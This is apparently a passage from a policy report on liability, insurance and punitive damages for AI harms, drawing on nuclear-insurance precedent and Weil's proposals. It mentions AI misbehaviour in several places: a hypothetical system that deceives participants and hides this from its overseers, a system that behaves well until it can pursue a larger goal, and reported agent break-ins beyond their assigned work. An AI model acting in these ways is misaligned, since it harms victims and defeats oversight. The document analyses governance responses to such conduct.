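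Two customers can also lose money together because their agents respond to each other, even if the agents use different models run by different companies. An insurer therefore can't spread this risk just by covering customers who use different models. It may not know which customers' agents trade with one another, and its past claims are a poor guide because an agent can become more dangerous when someone else's agent changes. Selling more policies in the same marketplace may increase the chance of a joint loss if the new customers' agents add to the feedback between agents.

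This conflicts with the solution for the fifty firms. One insurer that covered them all would have the strongest reason to demand precautions, but it would bear the whole loss if their agents failed together. Fifty separate insurers could survive the loss more easily, but none would gain enough from preventing it to demand those precautions.

### Trout's conditions

Trout examines when insurance reduces harm and when it only pays for it. For insurance to reduce harm, the insured companies must be taking too little care beforehand, or there is nothing for the insurer to correct. The insurer must also have a reason to prevent losses, which is more likely when it covers a few large customers for large sums. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer that sells thousands of small policies can wait for claims and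 adjust its prices.

Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, do best. Members of a mutual benefit directly when losses fall, and they can pressure careless members. The law also has to be clear and fairly strict. Under negligence, a liability insurer can save money by hiring lawyers to argue that its customers met industry standards, and an insurer that covered a whole industry might prefer those standards to stay low. Under strict liability, preventing accidents is more often the cheaper way to avoid paying claims.

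Insurers have the most trouble controlling harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos. Losses from interactions between agents usually appear much sooner, which is one point in favor of insuring against them.

These conditions are Trout's reason for preferring the narrow scheme mentioned in the section on Texas oil wells. It differs from a broad law as follows:

| Feature | Broad law | Narrow law |
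|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| What the policy covers | Everyday harms, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophic harms, with no exclusions for them |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Financially strong insurers that the developer doesn't own |
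| Trout's forecast | Insurers wait for claims data, and little improves | The insurer has to study the risk before any disaster |

The narrow law would need help from the government. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Trout expects the ordinary market to offer no cover beyond about $500 million. Governments could push developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers refuse. Nuclear insurers and operators have used both arrangements.

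Trout expects insurers to price a danger reasonably well once they have recognized it. Life insurers had models of pandemics before 2020 and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some paid heavily after courts rejected their view that their policies excluded pandemics. Insurers similarly failed to foresee the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. These failures weaken the case that insurers will foresee new kinds of interaction between agents, though Trout points out that governments did not foresee these disasters either. Trout would add a legal requirement to search for new dangers, but it would help only if somebody thought of the right one.

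The narrow law also leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to handle through liability. Trout would forbid insurers from excluding harm from the widespread use of agents, so a developer's policy could pay for a disaster in which its model played a part. But a liability policy pays only when the law holds the customer responsible. Trout concedes that insurers will always have difficulty covering harms that are spread thinly over many victims or have no traceable cause. After another Flash Crash, an insurer with $2 billion available might owe nothing because nobody could show that its customer was liable.

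### What victims pay for

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads work on AI liability at the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American judges. Many scholars want strict liability for AI because victims will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside the system. Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection to strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, arguing that these scholars overlook who pays for the insurance.

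Most people who suffer an injury already have health insurance or other cover of their own. If a company must also insure against the same injury, it adds the cost to its prices, and its customers pay for two policies. Suppose an AI product causes an average of $10 of injury per customer each year, and customers' own insurance covers it. A strict liability law makes the product 30% safer, so the average injury falls to $7. The company raises its price by $14, with $7 for damages and $7 for lawyers and administration, since Shavell found a dollar of costs for every dollar a victim receives. The customer gets the $7 in damages back on average, but has paid another $7 to avoid $3 of injury. At these costs, the law would help customers only if it cut injuries by more than half.

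The objection is strongest when the people harmed are the company's customers and already have insurance. It applies less to bystanders, who don't pay the higher price because they never bought the product. It also applies less to financial losses caused by other companies' agents, since many small businesses have no cover for them and the new exclusions are removing cover from some that had it.

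The objection also concerns who receives the money more than who pays it. Under Shavell's proposal for colliding cars, owners would pay damages to the state, and victims would rely on their own insurance. Applied to AI, this would avoid covering the same injury twice and still charge the companies for the harm, but it would be a poor solution for victims whose own insurers have just excluded AI.

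## Nuclear power: capped liability, shared insurance and the state as last payer

When insurers won't cover a danger and no company could pay for the damage, a government that still wants the activity has to find another payer. Since 1957, American law has dealt with this problem for nuclear power by capping what a reactor's owner can owe, making the whole industry share a large loss, and leaving anything beyond that to Congress. Reactors have also always been subject to federal regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor, stations inspectors at the plants and can order a plant to shut. The industry's record is therefore evidence about how liability works alongside ex ante regulation, not about whether it can replace that regulation.

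### The 1957 bargain

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. A serious accident seemed unlikely, but a 1957 government study estimated that the worst case could do $7 billion of property damage, and insurers together would cover no more than $60 million. Power companies and equipment suppliers told lawmakers that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft NRC report to Congress.

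The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 limited liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Each reactor owner had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody owed victims anything beyond that.

Over the next 25 years, Congress shifted the government's share of accident liability to the industry. From 1965, the federal promise shrank by a dollar for every dollar that private cover grew. In 1975, Congress made the owners of all large reactors share the cost of any accident too big for the private cover, at up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, those payments could total $400 million. Private cover had grown to $160 million, so the industry could pay the full $560 million cap, and the federal promise for large reactors fell to zero. The cap has since risen far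 higher. In 2024, Congress extended the NRC's deadline for bringing new reactors into the scheme to the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The law also makes the reactor's owner answer for all the damage to the public, whoever designed the reactor or made the part that failed. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defenses. A victim then has to prove that the release caused an injury and what the injury cost, but not that anyone was careless. Proving the cause can still be hard, since a cancer that appears 20 years later may have nothing to do with the plant. Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant can't claim on its home insurance.

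In 2025, the money available after an accident at a large reactor was as follows:

| Who pays | Most they would pay for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurers, through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, at up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge if that is not enough | About $750 million |
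| Congress, if it decides to | No set amount |

The industry's share is about $16.3 billion. The law limits each owner's payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount for victims would take almost seven years.

Private nuclear cover is cheap. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the maximum payout. Insurers told Trout that they might charge a frontier AI developer 6% to 10%. But private nuclear cover has hardly grown in real terms in nearly 70 years. The maximum payout is now about $500 million, and the $60 million limit of 1957 was worth more than that in 2019 prices.

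### What Three Mile Island cost

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. Under ordinary law, victims might have had to argue about whether the valve maker, the reactor's designer or the plant's owner was to blame. Under Price-Anderson, the money was ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children near the plant to leave. Insurers advanced living expenses to the families who left, paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

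The insurers spent about $71 million, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses. That is 69 cents of expenses for every dollar of claims, compared with a dollar or more in ordinary accident lawsuits.

The accident was a mild test, however, because it had no detectable effect on anyone's health and private insurance paid for everything. No American accident has required the shared payments, so nobody knows how readily the owners of 95 reactors would pay for someone else's mistake. NRC analysts calculated that the companies they studied could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor, and that smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle above that range. Limited liability companies own some of the reactors, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* reviewed the insurance rules for this arrangement in 2004. Such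 a subsidiary can shield its parent company from liability, as in the Texas oil industry.

The accident also showed that a reactor's owner can face large costs besides damages. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million and took around 12 years. The NRC feared that other owners could not pay for a similar cleanup, and it now requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance at each site.

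### Fukushima and liability without a cap

Japan's 1961 nuclear liability law also makes the operator pay without proof of fault and protects its suppliers, but it does not cap the operator's liability. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, and three reactors released radiation. The law had required the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), to carry ¥120 billion of cover for the plant, about $1.5 billion at the time. Private policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the cover came from the Japanese government, which had agreed to insure those risks.

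Damages to the public have since passed $90 billion, according to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service. That is about 60 times the required cover. TEPCO could not have raised the money and survived. In 2011, Japan created a public fund that borrows with the government's backing and passes the money to TEPCO. TEPCO and the country's other nuclear power companies are repaying it over decades, largely out of what their customers pay for electricity. In 2012, the state put another ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took a majority of the voting rights.

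Japan's unlimited liability therefore ended much as capped liability might have, with the state advancing the money and the rest of the industry sharing the bill, but Japan had to invent this arrangement after the accident. In the United States, existing rules would raise up to $47.8 billion from the industry after an accident involving three reactors at one site. Congress would have to decide who, if anyone, paid the other half of a bill as large as Fukushima's.

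Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO prepare for the tsunami. In 2008 an internal calculation suggested that a wave of more than 15 meters could reach the plant, whose defenses were designed for less than 6. TEPCO asked for more study and had not raised the defenses when the tsunami struck in 2011. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion for failing to act, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2025. Japan's regulators had not required higher defenses either, so the accident counts against ex ante regulation as much as against liability.

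### What the cap is worth to owners

Critics call the cap a subsidy. The Clamshell Alliance, an American anti-nuclear campaign, argues in *Inadequate Accident Insurance* that the industry still can't afford the risk of a catastrophe on its own, and asks what would happen if some owners couldn't or wouldn't pay their share. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money, probably sooner than they would get it through a lawsuit, and that the system has cost taxpayers little so far.

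The value of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody knows. Plant owners have estimated what the worst accident they can project would cost the surrounding area. Arceneaux and colleagues report that these estimates run from $6 billion to $56.8 billion, so damage from some plants could exceed the cap by about $40 billion. For those plants, the owner avoids an expected cost of about $400,000 a year if the annual chance of such an accident is one in 100,000, or $4 million if it is one in 10,000. The Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year in 2008, while academic estimates have ranged from about $2 million to more than $20 million.

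Even so, the cap probably weakens the owner's incentive less than the sharing does. If an accident does $10.5 billion of harm, insurers pay the first $500 million and the 95 reactors share the remaining $10 billion, at about $105 million each. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same as everyone else, about 1% of the harm. Another $1 billion of harm would have added only about $10.5 million to its share. The fifty firms in the section on the Flash Crash each bore two cents of every extra dollar of loss, so they had about twice as much reason to be careful. Because of the insurance, claims from the public give the owner little reason to prevent a large accident rather than a small one, and the prospect of losing the reactor gives it much more reason.

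### Do reactor owners police one another?

Defenders of the shared payments argue that they give every owner a reason to watch the others. American reactor owners do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants and circulates good practice. Membership is close to compulsory because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the power companies own, requires its members to join INPO and is the only insurer that sells the cleanup cover the NRC demands.

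According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), scholars who studied INPO found it very effective. In the best-known case, the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had ignored INPO's warnings about its management. After the NRC shut the plant on learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the NRC and the company's board, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The warnings carried weight partly because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

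The shared payments can't explain much of the industry's self-policing. When the owners founded INPO, an accident at someone else's reactor could cost each of them at most $5 million for every reactor they owned. An owner who expected such an accident once in a hundred years would have saved $50,000 a year per reactor by preventing it, which would not pay for many inspections. The owners had much more to fear from the government, which might have closed every plant after a second Three Mile Island. Trout lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action among the reasons that INPO succeeded. INPO is good evidence that an industry can police itself with a strong regulator behind it, but weak evidence that shared liability alone would have the same effect. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so nobody can cleanly separate INPO's contribution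 to safety from the regulator's.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more where it finds problems. Its ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and INPO's scores, according to Trout's 2025 article. The article also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's main study, from 1975, had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents and near-accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

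This comparison is some of the best evidence that insurers can predict a rare disaster better than a government, but it isn't quite fair. The government's estimate came out four years before Three Mile Island, and the 1981 study appeared two years after it. Nuclear insurance is also unusual because one pool covers every plant, so the pool keeps the benefit of any accident it prevents and can have engineers inspect the same pumps year after year.

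### Copying the model for AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposed a similar law for the developers of the most advanced AI models. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", Trout's term for events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have, and would have to insure against them. Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, makes more money available than unlimited liability that nobody can collect. Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. The paper presents insurance as an aid to regulation, not a replacement for it.

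Private insurers would stop well short of $200 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposed that the government insure the rest and charge developers a fee for each large training run. The old federal promise to reactor owners shows how such a fee can fail to reward care. The government set its fee in proportion to a plant's power output, so a careful owner paid the same as a careless one with an equally powerful reactor.

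To set better fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of particular disasters. Each expert would also predict how the others would answer, and the government would pay more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts call a model dangerous, but the group expected only 15% to. Those who called it dangerous score ln(30/15), or about 0.69. Those who called it safe made up 70% of the group instead of the expected 85%, so they score ln(70/85), or about −0.19. The method assumes that people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer usually has the highest expected score. Developers would still have a reason to call their own models safe, so Trout suggests excluding each developer's answers when the government calculates that developer's fee. Even honest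 answers wouldn't account for a disaster that none of the experts had imagined.

Other writers want the state to commit in advance to paying. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a government promising to cover the largest losses can set conditions in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or contributions to a fund. It treats the American nuclear scheme as a model, although Congress has promised only to consider paying. European law goes further by committing public money. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

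Terrorism insurance is another precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. In response, Congress passed a law in 2002 that required insurers to offer the cover again and promised federal money for the largest losses. An August 2026 article in AI Frontiers proposes adapting that program to AI.

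Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the other leading AI companies pay when one of them causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damage. The company at fault would normally have to use up its own money first. Each of the others would then pay a share based on how risky it was, judged by measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. The proposal is modelled on the American funds through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's customers, rather than on nuclear power.

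That last rule avoids the main weakness of the nuclear scheme. If a company with $40 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, it loses everything, and four equally risky rivals sharing the rest would each pay $15 billion. A 1% yearly chance of such a disaster at one company would cost each rival an expected $150 million a year. The same chance of an accident requiring the maximum payment would cost the owner of one reactor about $1.6 million a year. AI companies would therefore have a much stronger financial reason to watch one another.

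AI companies would also find it harder to cooperate on safety, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Most American power companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they had little to lose by sharing safety methods. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies can agree on safety standards, but that might also let established companies set standards that keep newcomers out. A disaster could also destroy much of the value of every AI company just when the surviving companies had to pay.

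In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani, who all work for the insurer AIUC, propose a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. It would do the work of both INPO and its partner insurer.

### Where the comparison fails

The NRC and the insurers have about 95 reactors to watch, each at a fixed address with a license and a known owner. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a single day in July 2026. No insurer could inspect every deployer's agents the way American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants. Most of these proposals would make only the few leading developers pay, but a deployer that owed nothing would have less reason to limit its agents' spending or watch what they did.

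Making one company liable for all the harm from a nuclear accident also works because the radiation comes from one plant. When agents from six companies cause a loss together, the loss has no single source, so the law would have to choose who pays by some other rule. It could reasonably choose the operator of the marketplace where the agents interact, but agents that meet on the open internet have no such operator.

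A nuclear accident is also easier to recognize than an AI incident. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, and the scheme covers the resulting harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Trout suggests defining one by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or the people and systems it affects. The Flash Crash shows how hard it would be to use the size of the loss, since most of the lost value soon came back.

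Any cutoff also leaves gaps. Price-Anderson requires shared payments only from reactors of at least 100 megawatts. A planned plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would produce 462 megawatts in total. Under the rules in force in early 2025, it would still need a private policy of no more than $74 million and would owe nothing toward accidents elsewhere. Trout's federal fee would apply only above a threshold of computing power, adjusted for efficiency, so it could miss several smaller models whose agents cause harm by interacting.

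Reactors change slowly, so an inspection stays useful for years, while AI companies replace their models every few months. A meltdown also ruins the owner's reactor, which gives the owner a reason to prevent one even if insurance pays every claim from the public. An AI company still has its models after its agents harm strangers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, although it lost research time.

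The state can cover the industry's losses only if a disaster leaves the state able to pay and people alive to compensate. Trout concedes that a government is judgment-proof too if a disaster threatens human survival, so it has no financial reason to act as insurer against such a disaster. The fee for each training run could still discourage developers from taking that risk, because they would pay it before anything went wrong.

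## Punitive damages for near-disasters: a proposal for losses that cannot be repaired

A court can make a company pay for a disaster only if the court still exists, someone is alive to sue and the company has the money. Human extinction would leave no claimants, and a disaster that brought down a government could leave no courts. Even if both survived, the damages for a million deaths would exceed any company's assets and insurance, so the threat of damages gives a company no more reason to prevent a disaster that kills ten million people than one that kills a million.

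### Paying for the risk instead of the disaster

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some accidents are small enough to compensate but reveal that the same system could have caused a catastrophe. In those cases, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Their size would reflect the catastrophe the company had risked, so the company would pay for that risk while courts still existed to enforce payment.

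Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

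The proposal would also have courts or legislatures treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers and deployers would have to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Weil would put some of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

Weil wants strict liability partly because, as Shavell argued, courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether a defendant should have done less of something. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all. A company could use every established technique and still take a large risk, because no known technique makes very capable systems reliably safe.

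Other proposals would apply only after a catastrophe. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill titled *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable once a model had killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or done $1 billion of property damage. This would help the victims of a $5 billion accident. But it would not apply to the clinical trial unless all 100 participants died, and it would give a company with $50 billion no more reason to avoid a $1 trillion loss than a $50 billion one.

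### How large the award should be

Suppose a company's system has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and the company should have that much at stake. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that the company could pay for. Each such accident should then carry $10 billion in punitive damages, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. In general, the award should be

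*q* · *L* / *p*,

where *q* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *p* is the chance of the payable accident.

If a safeguard halves the chance of catastrophe and the court recognizes this, the award falls to $5 billion. The company then saves an expected $50 million a year, which equals the safeguard's value to society. Without punitive damages, a developer with only $50 billion to lose would save an expected $2.5 million a year.

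The clinical trial award leaves out the division by *p*. An award of $2 billion is right only if a payable accident was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, the company's expected payment was only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award should have been $20 billion.

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) can produce either figure. One victim's punitive damages are

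*N* · (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) · (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>),

where *N* is the expected harm too large to compensate, *C*<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected. If *C*<sub>T</sub> is the expectation before the accident, the formula divides by the chance of the accident, as it should. But Weil also suggests that a jury could find *C*<sub>T</sub> by adding up the harm the system has actually done, and that gives the smaller figure.

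Whether the court divides by *p* affects companies' incentives. Suppose a company makes payable accidents half as common without making the catastrophe any less likely. If the court divides by *p*, the award doubles to $20 billion, and the company still expects to pay $100 million a year. If it doesn't, the company's expected payments fall by half, even though the catastrophe is just as likely and there are fewer accidents to warn of it.

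The last part of the formula awards more punitive damages for the accidents most closely related to the catastrophe. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of *E*<sub>P</sub> across all the compensable harm. Suppose punitive damages total $120 million, and two patients have suffered equal harm. The system deceived one of them, and precautions that halved the risk of such deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, so *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. The other received a wrong dose because of an arithmetic slip, and precautions that halved the risk of such slips would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, so *E*<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. *E*<sub>A</sub> is therefore 0.6, and the deceived patient receives $100 million and the other $20 million.

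### Awards that no company could pay

The scheme works only if payable accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, explains that if there are 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the awards would be:

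| Payable accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages per accident | Share that a company with $10 billion could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | All |
| 100 | $10 billion | All, with nothing left |
| 10 | $100 billion | 10% |

None of these awards could cover the risk of extinction. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Daniel Filan says American regulators value a life at about $10 million. The deaths of eight billion people would then be an $80 quadrillion loss, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the chance of an accident for which damages could be collected was 1%, the award would have to be $8 trillion to cover that cost.

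An award too large to collect still has some effect. A developer with $50 billion would lose everything in the accident, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, so it would have $500 million a year at stake, compared with $50,000 if only extinction itself could bankrupt it. But this is the wrong incentive, because it rewards the company for preventing the accident that leads to the award, whether or not that makes extinction less likely. Halving the risk of extinction would cut the award to $4 trillion, which would still bankrupt the company, so the company would gain nothing by doing it.

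Insurance could raise how much a company can pay, but Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. For frontier AI, the insurers Trout consulted would offer only a few hundred million. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a legislature would also have to change that rule. If insurers refused to cover a system, Weil would bar its deployment unless the company's investors put up the money. Weil concedes that this is partly ex ante regulation. It also requires a regulator to estimate the most harm each system could do.

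The prospect of a huge award could also make a company more reckless. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how a developer facing a ruinous judgment might race ahead with riskier systems, hoping to earn enough to survive. Lawsuits take years, so it would have time to try. Ramakrishnan is discussing ordinary damages for an enormous harm, but Weil's awards could put a company in the same position after a fairly small accident.

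### Will there be warnings?

In Weil's clinical trial example, the problem with the AI system showed up early. A more capable system with a larger goal might behave well until it had a real chance of achieving that goal, without causing a smaller accident first. Weil accepts that punitive damages would do little to reduce this danger. The threat of punitive damages can work without many accidents, but only if companies believe that an accident is likely to come before a catastrophe.

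There have been many accidents lately. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior by frontier models. These incidents make it less likely that dangerous systems will give no warning. They are weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, since investigators count only the misbehavior they notice.

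The accident also has to share a cause with the catastrophe. A jury may learn something about the risk of a much larger cyberattack from an agent that breaks into a company's servers, but little about whether a terrorist could use the same model to make a pathogen. If no smaller accident shares a cause with the worst danger, no court will ever award punitive damages for it.

Punitive damages also require a victim to sue. Hugging Face chose not to, so OpenAI would have paid none for the break-in even under Weil's rule. If only half of all victims sued, awards would have to be twice as large to deter as much. A possible share of $10 billion would persuade many victims to sue, though paying part of the award into a safety fund would weaken that incentive.

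### The estimate returns to the jury

Weil's rule requires a court to estimate the chance of a loss that hasn't happened, in addition to measuring the one that has, as it would under ordinary strict liability. Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and testing it for each one. Suppose tests put the chance that a system is able to shut down a national power grid at 10%, the chance that it would do so if able at 0.1%, and the harm at $1 trillion. That adds $100 million to *N*. The total for all the ways on the list is a minimum, because it leaves out any the testers missed.

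The jury would also have to base the award on the risk a reasonable company would have seen when it trained or deployed the system, and ignore what the accident later revealed. If one side's expert put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.01% and the other's put it at 0.0001%, and the accident the company could pay for had a 1% chance of happening, the award could be $10 billion or $100 million. The jury would have no record of past AI catastrophes to help it choose. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's expert could point out that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test worked, and the other side's expert could reply that the agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned work.

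Weil has two good answers. Regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict their rules should be, and they have to make it before anything has gone wrong. They must also know which precautions would work, while a jury setting punitive damages doesn't need to. The state therefore has to predict less under the proposal than under regulation, but much more than under ordinary strict liability.

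Weil also argues that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as their errors don't lean in one direction. That holds only if the company can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but half of all juries award $2 billion and the other half award $18 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with only $10 billion would pay either $2 billion or $10 billion, an average of $6 billion, which is too little.

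A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a checklist of ways an AI accident could resemble the start of a catastrophe, with damages multiplied for each item that applied. If every item doubled the award, for example, damages for an accident that matched eight would be 256 times the victims' loss. Weil told Filan that this seemed arbitrary, because the items are not equally important and many aren't yes-or-no questions. He added that a legislature could impose a better formula if someone devised one.

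Relying on tests also gives companies a reason to run fewer of them, because the results may appear in court. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst effects of liability for AI, since developers are best placed to discover the dangers. Legislatures could increase damages when a developer failed to look for harms, disclose them or hire independent evaluators. A jury could establish these facts without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

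### Near-disasters with several owners

When several firms' agents cause a near-disaster together, the jury's task is harder still. Each agent may be harmless by itself, like the two shops' pricing agents in the section on the Flash Crash, so testing it alone would suggest little risk. The jury would have to estimate how often such agents would meet in circumstances where they did far more harm, and no single firm has the information needed to make that estimate.

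Sharing the award among firms also weakens each firm's incentive to take precautions. If fifty firms shared responsibility for the 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss, each would keep only a fiftieth of what its precautions saved the group. Charging every firm the full award would restore the incentive, but the firms would then owe a total of $500 billion after one accident.

Weil has considered cases where one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it. In most states, all three could be jointly and severally liable. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that joint and several liability does little for the largest losses, because it raises the maximum victims can collect by less than a factor of ten.

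Interaction also undermines Weil's reason for preferring liability to a tax. Weil favors a tax on greenhouse gases because nobody can trace a storm to a particular ton of carbon dioxide, and every ton does about the same damage. AI seems to differ on both counts, since victims can often identify the system that hurt them, and two systems of the same size can carry very different risks. But when agents interact, a loss can be as hard to trace as a storm, and AI still has no unit to tax that is comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide.

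### What American law allows

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a much higher bar than carelessness. Weil would drop that requirement but thinks courts are unlikely to agree. Courts could treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous without affecting other industries, but they could not drop the malice requirement for AI alone. They would also have no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that never happened. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the times injurers escape paying, so that if one victim in four collects, the court awards four times the loss. Their approach doesn't require malice either, and courts have not adopted it.

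The Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and the clinical trial awards are 200 times compensation. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million award for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt is outside the case. Weil thinks a statute might survive because it would warn companies in advance. It would also take effect sooner than a rule that courts develop one case at a time.

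Ramakrishnan thinks existing law already does some of what Weil proposes. A developer that defended itself by saying it had no way to reduce a serious danger would risk punitive damages, because knowingly disregarding a serious risk is recklessness. This could deter the worst conduct, but it probably wouldn't deter a careful company from accepting a very small chance of an enormous loss, which is the case Weil's proposal was meant to address.

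### Centerpiece or supplement?

Weil wrote the 2024 *Centerpiece* article as a reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). That paper describes liability as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI, and as a useful addition afterward because it can encourage companies to do more than the rules require. But van der Merwe et al. would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Court cases can take years or decades, and most settle without producing a ruling that guides anyone else. Some harms, such as interference in elections, give no particular person a claim. Liability also relies on companies judging their own risks, so the ones that most underestimate the danger may release the most models.

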